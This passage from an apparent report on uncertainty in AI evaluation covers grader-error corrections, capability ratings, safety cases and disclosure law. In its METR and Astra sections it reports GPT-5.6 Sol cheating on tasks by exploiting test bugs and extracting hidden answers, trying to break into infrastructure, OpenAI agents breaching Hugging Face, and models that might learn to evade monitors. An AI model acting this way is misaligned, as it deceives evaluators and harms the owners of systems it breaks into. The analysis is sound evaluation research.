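A forecast is harder to check when decisions based on it change the outcome. Salting a road does not change the temperature, so a temperature forecast can still be compared with what happened, but the Bank's decisions affect inflation. If a forecast of 4% leads the committee to raise interest rates and inflation comes in at 2.5%, the forecast may have been right about what would have happened without the increase. To deal with this, the Bank bases its forecasts on the interest rates that financial markets expect, and anyone who scores them has to take that assumption into account. The same problem arises when an office reviewer corrects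 a model's doubtful answer, but it is easier to fix. The log should keep the model's original answer and stated confidence, or the correction will make the model look better than it was.

### The case that the lessons carry over

Weather forecasting suggests that an organisation can check and correct a system's probabilities by comparing them with outcomes, without understanding how the system produces them. An office assistant that answers 200 questions a day produces cases to check far faster than a central bank does. If reviewers mark a random 20 answers each working day, they will have marked 1,000 after ten weeks, enough to estimate an error rate of about 20% to within 2.5 percentage points.

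The supplier may have replaced the model by then. Weather services, which keep upgrading their models, reduce the same problem by running each new version on past dates and comparing the results with the weather that followed. An office could likewise test each new model on its stored questions before switching. It would need to store the correct answer to every question, not just whether the old model was right, and keep the questions out of the new model's training text.

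The findings about readers may transfer more easily, since they concern people rather than the source of the forecast. If readers pull "very likely" towards 50% when climate scientists write it, they may well do the same when a chatbot writes it, and a number beside the phrase is easy to add. The evidence on protecting trust is less consistent. The screenshot experiment by Warren, Eser and colleagues found no significant effect once the outcome was known. However, its participants saw only one answer, while the people salting roads used a series of forecasts and could learn how reliable the numbers were.

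### The case that they do not

A 30% chance of rain always refers to the same kind of event, but a language model's "30% likely to be wrong" may refer to a calculation, a contract summary or a ruling about a laptop. The model can be overconfident on one kind of task and underconfident on another. Keeping a separate record for each kind solves this problem but makes each sample smaller. Splitting the 1,000 marked answers among 20 kinds of task leaves 50 for each, which raises the margin of error from 2.5 percentage points to about 11.

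Errors are also correlated. If the office changes its purchasing policy and the assistant keeps quoting the old one, hundreds of answers will be wrong for the same reason, just as one shock can make a dozen of the Bank's forecasts wrong. Those answers provide far less evidence than the same number of independent answers would.

Employees who get a better assistant start asking it harder questions, and the stored cases are no guide to how well it will answer them. A new weather model, by contrast, forecasts the same atmosphere as the old one. Weather services also find out whether it rained, while a wrong answer about contractors may stay unnoticed until someone audits the purchase.

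These objections are strong for a general-purpose assistant but much weaker for a narrow, repetitive job such as sorting invoices, where the cases are similar and the accounts show the right answer within weeks. An organisation can therefore hope for calibration like that of weather forecasts on its routine tasks if it pays to have the assistant's answers scored. If it has never scored a certain kind of question, it has no record for correcting the assistant's percentages. The IPCC's confidence scale is then a better guide than its likelihood scale. Instead of giving a percentage, the assistant can report which documents it found, how far they agree and what it could not find.

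## Uncertainty in evaluation reports and release decisions

To measure how often its assistant is right, an organisation usually has a second language model, rather than paid human markers, grade thousands of answers. It reports the pass rate, which managers and auditors use as evidence, for example when deciding whether to release a new version. They are uncertain about an average or a model's abilities, not about a single answer on a user's screen. The grader's mistakes add to this uncertainty.

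### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

Suppose a grader passes 70% of an office assistant's answers. Its *sensitivity*, the share of right answers that it passes, is 90%. Its *specificity*, the share of wrong answers that it fails, is 60%, so it also passes 40% of the wrong ones. The pass rate mixes the two groups:

*observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)*

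*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) solves this equation for the true rate, a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

*true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)*

In this example, the formula gives (0.7 + 0.6 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.6 − 1) = 0.3 / 0.5 = 60%. To check, take 100 answers of which 60 are right. The grader passes 54 of the right answers and 16 of the 40 wrong ones, a total of 70, which matches the raw score of 70%. If the managers had agreed to release the assistant at a true rate of 65% or more, the raw score would mislead them into releasing it.

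The denominator, 0.5 here, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that passes right and wrong answers equally often. With a J of 0.5, a true improvement of 10 points raises the pass rate by only 5. This grader's pass rate is too high when the true rate is below 80% and too low when it is above.

### How much uncertainty the correction adds

If the 70% comes from 1,000 graded answers, its 95% margin of error is about 2.8 points either way. Dividing by 0.5 doubles this to 5.7 points, even if the organisation knows the grader's sensitivity and specificity exactly. Normally it has to estimate them by having people mark a sample of answers. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a variance that includes this extra error:

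*variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²*

Here p is the observed rate, n the number of graded answers, θ the corrected rate, q₁ the sensitivity and q₀ the specificity. The people marking the sample found m₁ right answers and m₀ wrong ones. If they found 120 of 200 answers right and 80 wrong, the three terms in the brackets are 0.00021, 0.00048 and 0.00027. The margin is then 12 points, so the true rate could plausibly be between 48% and 72%, and the managers can't tell whether it reaches 65%. Having the model grade a million more answers would reduce the margin only to about 11 points, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 200 marked answers.

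The organisation could also ignore the grader and use the 200 human marks directly, if they come from a random sample of the assistant's answers. A third method, PPI++, starts with the pass rate from the human marks. It then subtracts the grader's pass rate on the marked sample from its pass rate on the large set, and adds a fraction of the difference, chosen to keep the variance low. The table compares the methods for this example.

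| Method | Estimate | 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pass rate on 1,000 answers | 70% | 2.8 |
| Corrected, grader's error rates known exactly | 60% | 5.7 |
| Corrected, error rates estimated from 200 marked answers | 60% | 12.1 |
| The 200 marked answers alone | 60% | 6.8 |
| Marked answers adjusted with PPI++ | 60% | 5.9 |

The raw pass rate has the smallest margin and is the only estimate that is 10 points off.

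Lee and colleagues worked out when the correction beats human marks alone, assuming unlimited graded answers. By their formula, a grader that is equally good at recognising right and wrong answers must judge at least 85% of each correctly. At 85%, the correction helps only if the true rate is near 50%. At 90%, it helps for true rates between 17% and 83%. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers, none of the seven graders they tested met the condition, though stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. GPT-4.1-mini did meet it on AlpacaEval, another benchmark.

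### Reusing the grader's error rates

If a new version of the assistant gets more answers right, the old human marks no longer describe it, but the grader's sensitivity and specificity may be unchanged. Lee and colleagues show that the corrected rate stays unbiased if they are, so the organisation can then reuse its marked sample for the correction.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines what happens when the grader's error rates change between model versions. Suppose the old version is right 60% of the time and the new one only 55%, but the new one writes more convincingly, so the grader catches 40% of its wrong answers instead of 60%. The pass rate rises from 70% to 76.5%, and correcting it with the old error rates gives an estimated accuracy of 73%. The correction doubles the apparent gain from 6.5 points to 13, although the new version is actually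 5 points worse.

Fiedler found a reversal of this kind in real data. Two graders, Gemma 4 31B and Mistral Large, marked answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to biology questions from MMLU-Pro. Gemma 4 had a J of 0.53 on Qwen's answers and 0.18 on Gemma 3's. Mistral Large had 0.38 and 0.09, and the lower value was compatible with zero, so it may not have been able to tell Gemma 3's right answers from its wrong ones. A comparison that used the same grader error rates for both models ranked them in the wrong order with high confidence in biology. In mathematics, Gemma 4's values were similar for the two models (0.67 and 0.64) and the estimates held up relatively well.

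Fiedler recommends measuring and reporting J separately for each model. People must then mark some of each model's answers, so reuse saves less than expected. The report also has to keep these figures for later decisions to restrict or roll back a system, which Xia and colleagues count among the uses of such evidence. Whoever makes those decisions will need to know how the grader erred on that version of the system.

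### METR's three estimates for one model

No formula can correct a score when people disagree about what should count as a success. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, ran into this problem in June with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR was measuring the model's *50% time horizon*, which is the time a skilled person would need for a software task that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task disallowed. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

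| How cheating counts | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Not at all (attempt discarded) | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | – |

The interval of 5 to 40 hours shows how much the estimate could vary by chance under the standard scoring rule. It doesn't include the effect of choosing another rule, and both of the other estimates lie outside it. Someone who saw only "11.3 hours, 95% interval 5–40" would wrongly conclude that the data made 71 hours very unlikely under any scoring rule.

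A model's measured success rate can depend on how evaluators score cheating, and more data would not remove this dependence. Suppose a model attempts 20 tasks that each take a person 16 hours. It solves six honestly, fails eight and cheats on six. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 43% (6 of 14) if the cheated attempts are left out, and 60% if cheating counts as success. Its time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, is therefore below 16 hours under the first two rules and above 16 hours under the third. With 2,000 tasks and the same proportions, each rate would be more precise, but the differences between them would be the same.

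Counting cheating as failure measures what the model achieves within the rules, which matters to a company that wants to give it a long programming job. Counting it as success measures the score the model can reach by any means. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating estimates what the model would achieve if it never cheated, provided that the tasks it cheated on resemble the others. After discarding these attempts, METR had no data left for several informative long tasks, which helps explain the very wide interval. According to The Decoder, only five of the suite's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more, so losing a few leaves little data on tasks of that length.

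The standard rule can make a model look less dangerous than it is. A model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly, and breaking into a hidden test suite may itself be a dangerous skill. An average of the three estimates would not give any reader the figure they need, so METR was right to report them separately.

METR did not consider any of the three robust. It relied instead on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied, and concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. It therefore did not believe that the model could fully automate AI research. This conclusion is plausible, but a past trend is weak evidence that a new model still follows it, and detecting departures from the trend is one purpose of an evaluation. OpenAI had the right to review and approve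 METR's post. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, and warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

The number of detected incidents is just as hard to interpret, because the share of incidents the monitor catches is unknown. Ten detected incidents suggest about 12 in total if the monitor catches 80% of incidents, and about 100 if it catches 10%. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and reported the model's overt misbehaviour, but said it could become more worried if future models showed much less of it, because they might have learned to evade detection.

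### How "cannot rule out" moves the burden of proof

A developer may have to decide on a release before the evidence is clear. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of dangerous capability. A "High" model significantly increases existing risks of severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A "Critical" model creates a new kind of threat. High models need safeguards before release, and Critical models need them during development too. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and other evidence, then makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership, which decides.

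In February 2026, OpenAI treated a model as having High cybersecurity capability for the first time. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says the company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached this level, but could not rule it out. The model passed the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's cyber benchmarks, which cover hacking challenges, flaws in web applications and attacks on a simulated network. OpenAI regards passing all three as necessary but not sufficient for a High rating, partly because the simulated network has no active defenders.

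Tests of this kind are more informative when a model fails them. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of having High capability before testing, and that models with the capability pass all three tests 95% of the time, while models without it do so 40% of the time. If the model fails any of the tests, the chance that it has the capability drops to about 2%. If it passes all three, the chance rises to about 37%, so the model still probably lacks the capability.

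Whether such a model must have safeguards depends on who bears the burden of proof. If someone must show that the model is dangerous before safeguards become mandatory, a 37% chance is not enough, and the model can be released without them. If the developer must show that the model is not dangerous, safeguards are required on the same evidence. The cost-loss rule supports the second approach when harm would be severe. If safeguards cost 1 and releasing a dangerous model without them causes an average loss of 50, they are worthwhile whenever the chance of danger is above 2%.

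The phrase "cannot rule out" doesn't give a probability. It could describe a 3% chance or a 60% chance, so a reader who weighs the possible losses differently from OpenAI can't use it to decide what precautions to take. The reader learns that OpenAI has applied a precautionary rule, but not how worried the company is.

Taken literally, the phrase would apply to every model, because OpenAI treats any test result as a lower bound on what a model can do, since better tools and methods may bring out more. But the company had rated earlier models below High after they missed the threshold on at least one benchmark. The burden of proof therefore moves to the developer only after a model has reached the threshold on every test, and a test that fails to bring out a model's full ability could leave a dangerous model without the extra safeguards.

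Small differences between scores can also matter near a threshold. GPT-5.3-Codex did no better than its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, on the hacking challenges, but scored 90% against 87% on the web applications. With 34 challenges and three attempts at each, that gap is about three attempts out of 102, which chance could easily produce. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.2-Codex below High because it lacked consistency.

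### From "cannot rule out" to "Critical"

OpenAI's wording for its next major model, Astra, changed twice in under four weeks.

| Date (2026) | OpenAI's position on Astra | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | It "cannot rule out" the Critical level in cybersecurity | *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* |
| 18 August | "Preliminary evidence" suggests that Astra may meet the threshold | *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* |
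| 1 September | It now believes that Astra meets the threshold | *Path to Astra* |

OpenAI began taking precautions before the finding. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced stricter security controls and a pause in any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet them. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), also from OpenAI, linked the need for stronger safeguards to Astra and to a separate incident in which other OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

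OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports working attacks as well as benchmark scores. Astra scored 100% on a test of writing exploits for known flaws, but those flaws may have been in its training data. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 recently disclosed flaws, during which Astra found and exploited two previously unknown ones. In sessions led by experts, it also produced working attacks on a well-protected browser and operating system. Unlike a benchmark score, a working attack proves that the model can carry it out. Rating Astra still took judgement, because one route to the Critical level requires such exploits in "many" hardened systems and the other requires novel attack strategies from start to finish.

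A Critical rating also raises the question of whether the safeguards are good enough. OpenAI concluded that they were. In tests that try to trick a model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If an attacker had an independent 8.5% chance on each try, eight tries would give about an even chance of at least one success, so the additional monitoring and access restrictions matter a great deal. In another test, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into the surrounding infrastructure in 56% of runs and Astra never did. Interpreting that zero requires knowing the number of runs, because no attempts in 100 runs would still be compatible with a true rate of up to 3%.

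OpenAI's 2025 framework required it to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified suitable safeguards. In the same document, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the rewriting was under way on 18 August, after OpenAI had said that Astra might be Critical. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and held back a large training run until 28 August, when it judged that new security requirements were in place. The company thus set the thresholds, rated the model and judged its own safeguards sufficient.

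Precaution also has drawbacks. Constantin puts the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%, and OpenAI expects its safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work. A Critical rating does not prevent a release. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to a small group of vetted customers in November.

### Safety cases and the probabilities in them

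A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It divides a main claim into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power use safety cases. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It described full safety cases as an aspiration, because each new level of capability adds complexity that makes the same rigour hard to achieve.

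A safety case usually ends in a plain statement that the risk is acceptable. Safety engineers have long debated whether to attach probabilities to such claims. Suppose a case rests on three premises: that the developer has identified all the main ways the model could cause harm (95% likely to be true), that the tests brought out the model's full ability (90%), and that the safeguards work as well outside the laboratory as in it (95%). If the case needs all three and they are independent, the probability that it holds is about 81%. With these estimates, reviewers can see that the premise about testing is the weakest and that further work should start there. Decision makers can also compare the remaining doubt with a threshold.

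Premises can fail together, as the steps of an agent's run often do. This matters little for the three premises above, because the probability that all three hold stays between 80% and 90%, but it matters a great deal for layers of protection. The *Preparedness Framework* lists three possible claims about misuse: the model refuses harmful requests, monitors catch users who get past the refusals, and only trusted people have access. If each layer fails against 10% of serious attackers, all three fail against 0.1% of them when the failures are independent, but against 10% when the same attackers defeat every layer. For example, a stolen account belonging to a trusted customer could weaken both access control and monitoring.

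Another objection is that nobody can check the numbers. A weather service can compare thousands of forecasts with outcomes, but developers have made few safety cases for frontier models, and severe harm should be too rare to provide a record. The 90% for testing is therefore an expert's opinion, and multiplying it by two other opinions gives a figure that looks more objective than it is. The calculation also leaves out any premise the developer overlooked.

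The chance that a safety case is flawed can add more risk than the risk calculated in it. Suppose a safety case gives a one-in-a-million chance of severe harm, but there is a 1% chance that its reasoning is seriously flawed, in which case the chance of harm is 1%. The overall chance of harm is then about one in 10,000, a hundred times the stated figure. Improving the calculation would hardly change this, but an independent review that found such flaws might.

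These objections count against using a single final probability to authorise a release. They count less against using rough probabilities to find the premises that most need evidence, because only the ranking has to be about right. A decision maker can also ask how far each premise's probability would have to fall before the decision changed. This is easier to defend than giving an exact figure.

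### What the law requires developers to disclose

The EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and which metrics were used to measure its accuracy (Article 15). Under Article 13, the instructions must also describe known circumstances that could affect the expected accuracy and, where applicable, include information that helps the organisation using the system interpret its output. An assistant that only answers questions about purchasing rules would probably not count as high-risk.

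Neither article expressly requires a confidence interval, a grader's error rates or a probability for each answer. If a provider measured accuracy with a model grader, it is unclear from the text whether the provider could declare the raw 70% or would have to correct it to 60%. The Act asks the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, which could clarify this.

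Annex XI of the EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to document their evaluation results, criteria and metrics, and their method for identifying limitations. They must give this documentation to the EU's AI Office on request but don't have to publish it. An official could therefore ask how a developer scored cheating in its evaluations, but customers might never find out.

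California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, including the results and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. It does not prescribe how to report uncertainty. If a developer's results depended on the scoring rule as strongly as METR's did, it could publish one estimate with its interval without breaking any specific rule, unless omitting the other estimates made the summary materially misleading.

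## How research on model internals compares with research on decisions

Xia and colleagues surveyed how uncertainty signals travel and concluded that research on signals inside models is the most developed. They judged research on signals that pass between software components to be moderately developed, and research on how people and institutions use the signals in decisions to be much thinner. They also considered the evidence on individuals clearer than the evidence on institutions.

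### The evidence behind the claim

Xia and colleagues place each mechanism at the furthest level its signal reaches, so a paper that takes a score from inside a model and tests it on users counts as work on people. They don't report how they searched for papers, how they chose which to include, or how many they found at each level. As examples, they cite 23 works for signals inside models, 30 for software systems and five for people and institutions, with three works appearing at two levels.

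These numbers support the claim about people and institutions but not the order of the other two levels. Methods inside models may well be more mature, but the survey doesn't measure maturity. Its examples also leave out semantic entropy, which belongs to the level that is supposed to be the most developed.

The two works on people are the hedging experiment by Kim and colleagues, which used random hedges that carried no real signal from the model, and a visual tool for analysts. The three works on institutions are a template for safety cases, the correction for model graders by Lee and colleagues, and a method for detecting inconsistent outputs in financial software. Xia and colleagues don't describe an institution using any of these three to make a decision. Their view that individuals are better studied still fits the evidence in earlier sections, where researchers tested individuals in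 controlled experiments but learned about institutions mostly from interviews, court records and published documents.

Xia and colleagues suggest that the imbalance probably exists because a model's internal signals are easier to measure than outcomes further from the model. For example, the Nairobi trial followed patients for two weeks but was too small to show whether the tool improved their health.

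### Counts from other reviews

Lin and colleagues documented how they selected papers. They searched five databases, had two people classify each paper independently, and arrived at a core of 120 papers on uncertainty in language models and agents. They sorted these by the source of uncertainty, the method, and the stage of the agent's work, such as planning or retrieval. Deferring to someone else counts as a method, but none of the stages covers what that person then decides. The most common combination of stage and method is sampling applied to retrieval, with 18 papers. Lin and colleagues suggest this may be because retrieval tasks are short and often come with marked answers, which fits the explanation that researchers study what is easy to measure.

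Another review, *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026), shows which outcomes researchers measured in 67 papers from the ACL Anthology, an archive of research on language technology. About 60% used AUROC, a metric that requires marking each answer right or wrong. Software marked the answers in 61 papers, and only 14 of those compared its marks with human ones.

Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, compared 17 earlier surveys, benchmarks and position papers. They classified 16 as addressing whether answers are correct, 11 as covering calibration measures, eight as covering ranking measures, and none as covering decision-based measures. They chose these categories partly to set their own survey apart, so a different scheme might show a smaller gap.

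The questions in *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models* (2025) also leave out users' decisions. They cover what uncertainty means for these models, how to calibrate it, how well the methods work and what is missing. The categories in *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise end with the model's prediction.

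Reviews of human-AI decision making start from the user. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 papers, selected from 729 search results, that objectively measured whether people relied on an AI's advice appropriately. Twenty of the papers tested novices, and seven simulated the AI. Attempts to improve reliance had a positive effect in seven studies, a negative effect in five and no explicit effect in six.

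The difference between 120 papers and 22 doesn't measure the gap between the fields, because the reviews selected papers differently. Lin and colleagues included preprints, while Raees and Papangelis excluded preprints and studies that measured only accuracy or agreement. Raees and Papangelis also covered all AI advice, whether or not it came with a sign of uncertainty. None of these reviews counts the studies that follow an uncertainty signal from a language model to a person's decision.

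A new workshop gives some idea of how small that area is. Gajcin, Jeromela and colleagues (*CURE2026*, 2026) organised the workshop because technical workshops on uncertainty did not focus on how users see and use it, and because researchers had not agreed on guidelines for communicating it. The workshop accepted four of six submissions, including one on how philosophers' opinions of generative AI changed over three years and another on avatars and emojis in a shopping chatbot. A half-day event in its first year is weak evidence, but it didn't uncover a large body of unpublished work.

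### Easy to measure, but often measured badly

Marking answers with software reduces the work of studying internal signals, but it can distort the results. Ilia and Aziz tested this with 300 factual questions, four open models with up to 8 billion parameters, and seven uncertainty signals, including semantic entropy and stated confidence. They ranked the signals by AUROC, first with human marks and then with marks from various programs.

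On trivia questions answered by Qwen's 7-billion-parameter model, the signal that ranked first when people marked the answers had an average rank of 1.5 out of 7 when the most accurate programs marked them. Its average rank was about 6 when the programs had medium or poor accuracy. Across the experiment, marking errors hurt the rankings of the best signals most. Language models tended to be among the more accurate markers, but only 26 of the 67 papers used one. The literature on internal signals is larger than the literature on decisions, but many of its comparisons might therefore have come out differently if people had marked the answers.

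### Older research under other names

The main objection to Xia and colleagues' claim is that a survey of language model systems leaves out most research on decisions. Forecasters had a rule for acting on probabilities by the 1950s, and intelligence agencies have tested ways of expressing doubt since the 1970s. Psychologists have long studied people who receive advice before making a judgement, and engineers have studied trust in automation. Lin and colleagues warn that a topic may look neglected in their review because another research community uses different terms for it.

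Despite this objection, the claim holds if we limit it to language models, as Xia and colleagues mostly do. But organisations can find some evidence on how people respond to a stated probability in older research. For institutions, that record is much richer than the three works in the survey. It includes a prediction market that ran for years inside the US intelligence agencies and three decades of published inflation forecasts.

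The older fields did study some free text and some systems that change between versions, since intelligence reports are free text and weather services regularly upgrade their models. However, an agency's official table fixes what "likely" means for all its analysts, while a new language model may hedge more or less often than the last one, or use the same phrase for a different probability. Its answers may also mix well-supported claims with guesses, while a forecast gives a road manager one number about one event.

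The older findings are therefore a good guide to how people read a phrase or a percentage once they notice it, but not to whether they will notice one doubtful claim in a page of fluent text, or whether habits learned with one model will suit its successor.

### How the two literatures work

| | Research on model internals | Research on decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of analysis | A token, an answer or an agent's run | A choice by a person or an institution |
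| Measure of success | How well the signal separates right answers from wrong ones | Whether people follow right advice and reject wrong advice, and what their errors cost |
| Main cost | Computing time and marking | Participants' time |
| Reproducibility | Good with open models and published code, but sensitive to who marks the answers | Possible with stored answers, but participants differ |
| Ageing | Many results need retesting on each new model | Findings about wording last longer than findings about reliance |

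The two measures of success can give different results. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment in which people accepted an AI's recommendations more often when the AI showed high confidence, but did not make better decisions. They struggled with the same cases as the AI, so they couldn't improve on its low-confidence answers.

Suppose the office assistant gives 100 answers, of which 80 are right. A signal flags 20 answers, of which 15 are wrong, which gives it an AUROC of 0.84. If employees work out the flagged questions themselves and get 12 right, the total rises from 80 right answers to 87. If they get only 5 right, as the assistant did, the total stays at 80. The AUROC is the same in both cases, so an engineer who looks only at that number can't tell whether the signal will help.

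Marked answers are also much easier to reuse than participants. Ilia and Aziz obtained human marks for 1,200 answers and used them to evaluate all seven signals, and anyone who proposes an eighth can reuse them. Mei and colleagues paid 12 participants $10 each for a preliminary study of how people deal with doubtful passages. They needed another 18 participants to test the tool they then built, and testing a different design would require a new group.

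Studies of decisions don't always become outdated faster than studies of model internals. Researchers can still show people the answers that Kim and colleagues collected from Copilot in 2023, whereas a probe trained on one model's hidden states can't simply be reused on the model's successor. But people may react differently to the same answers after three more years of using chatbots. Studies that use a simulated AI don't depend on any one product, though the simulation may not resemble any real product.

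Records of real conversations would show current users interacting with current models. Their main weakness, as *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out, is that they contain what users type next but little about what users believe or later decide.

### What a joint study would look like

Many experiments with people have lacked informative signals, which researchers who study internals could supply. Researchers who study decisions could identify a better quantity for those signals to estimate. Lin and colleagues describe one, the *intervention advantage*, which is the expected benefit of stepping in minus the expected benefit of letting an agent continue. An agent may be equally likely to open the wrong file and to email the wrong person, but a warning about the email is worth more because only the email is hard to undo. Estimating the intervention advantage requires data on how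 people respond to warnings.

A study that joins the two literatures could work as follows.

1. The researchers keep one version of the office assistant fixed and store its answers to several hundred real questions, with the internal signal for each. Staff who know the policies mark the answers.
2. Using separate questions, the researchers calibrate the signal. They then flag every answer with a chance of error above 10%.
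3. They randomly divide employees into three groups. One sees no flags, one sees the real flags, and one sees the same number of flags shuffled among the answers. Each employee stays in one group, because a warning on one answer can make people more careful with others.
4. Employees know that a check counts as a loss of 1 and an error as a loss of 10. The researchers record what they check and what they decide.
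5. Managers receive the resulting records, half of them with the signals and half without. They decide which kinds of question the assistant may answer without review.
6. The researchers repeat the study with new employees when the supplier releases the next version of the model.

The difference between shuffled flags and no flags shows the effect of seeing warnings at all. The difference between real and shuffled flags shows the value of the information in the signal. For the 100 answers in the example above, suppose employees check half of the flagged answers and nothing else, and that a check always finds any error. The total loss is 135 with real flags and 190 with shuffled ones, so the information reduces the loss by 55. If employees checked every answer with a real flag, the loss would fall from 135 to 70. That difference of 65 is the loss from ignoring good warnings, which a better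 display or training might reduce but a better probe would not.

Detecting a difference of that size with 80% power would take about 660 decisions in each group if the decisions were independent. The study would need more than that because one person's decisions tend to resemble each other, but it should still be feasible, since Kim and colleagues recorded more than 3,000 answers. Studying the managers would be harder because each makes only a few decisions about a whole record, and most organisations have few managers. Researchers would probably have to recruit from many organisations to learn whether the signals changed those decisions.
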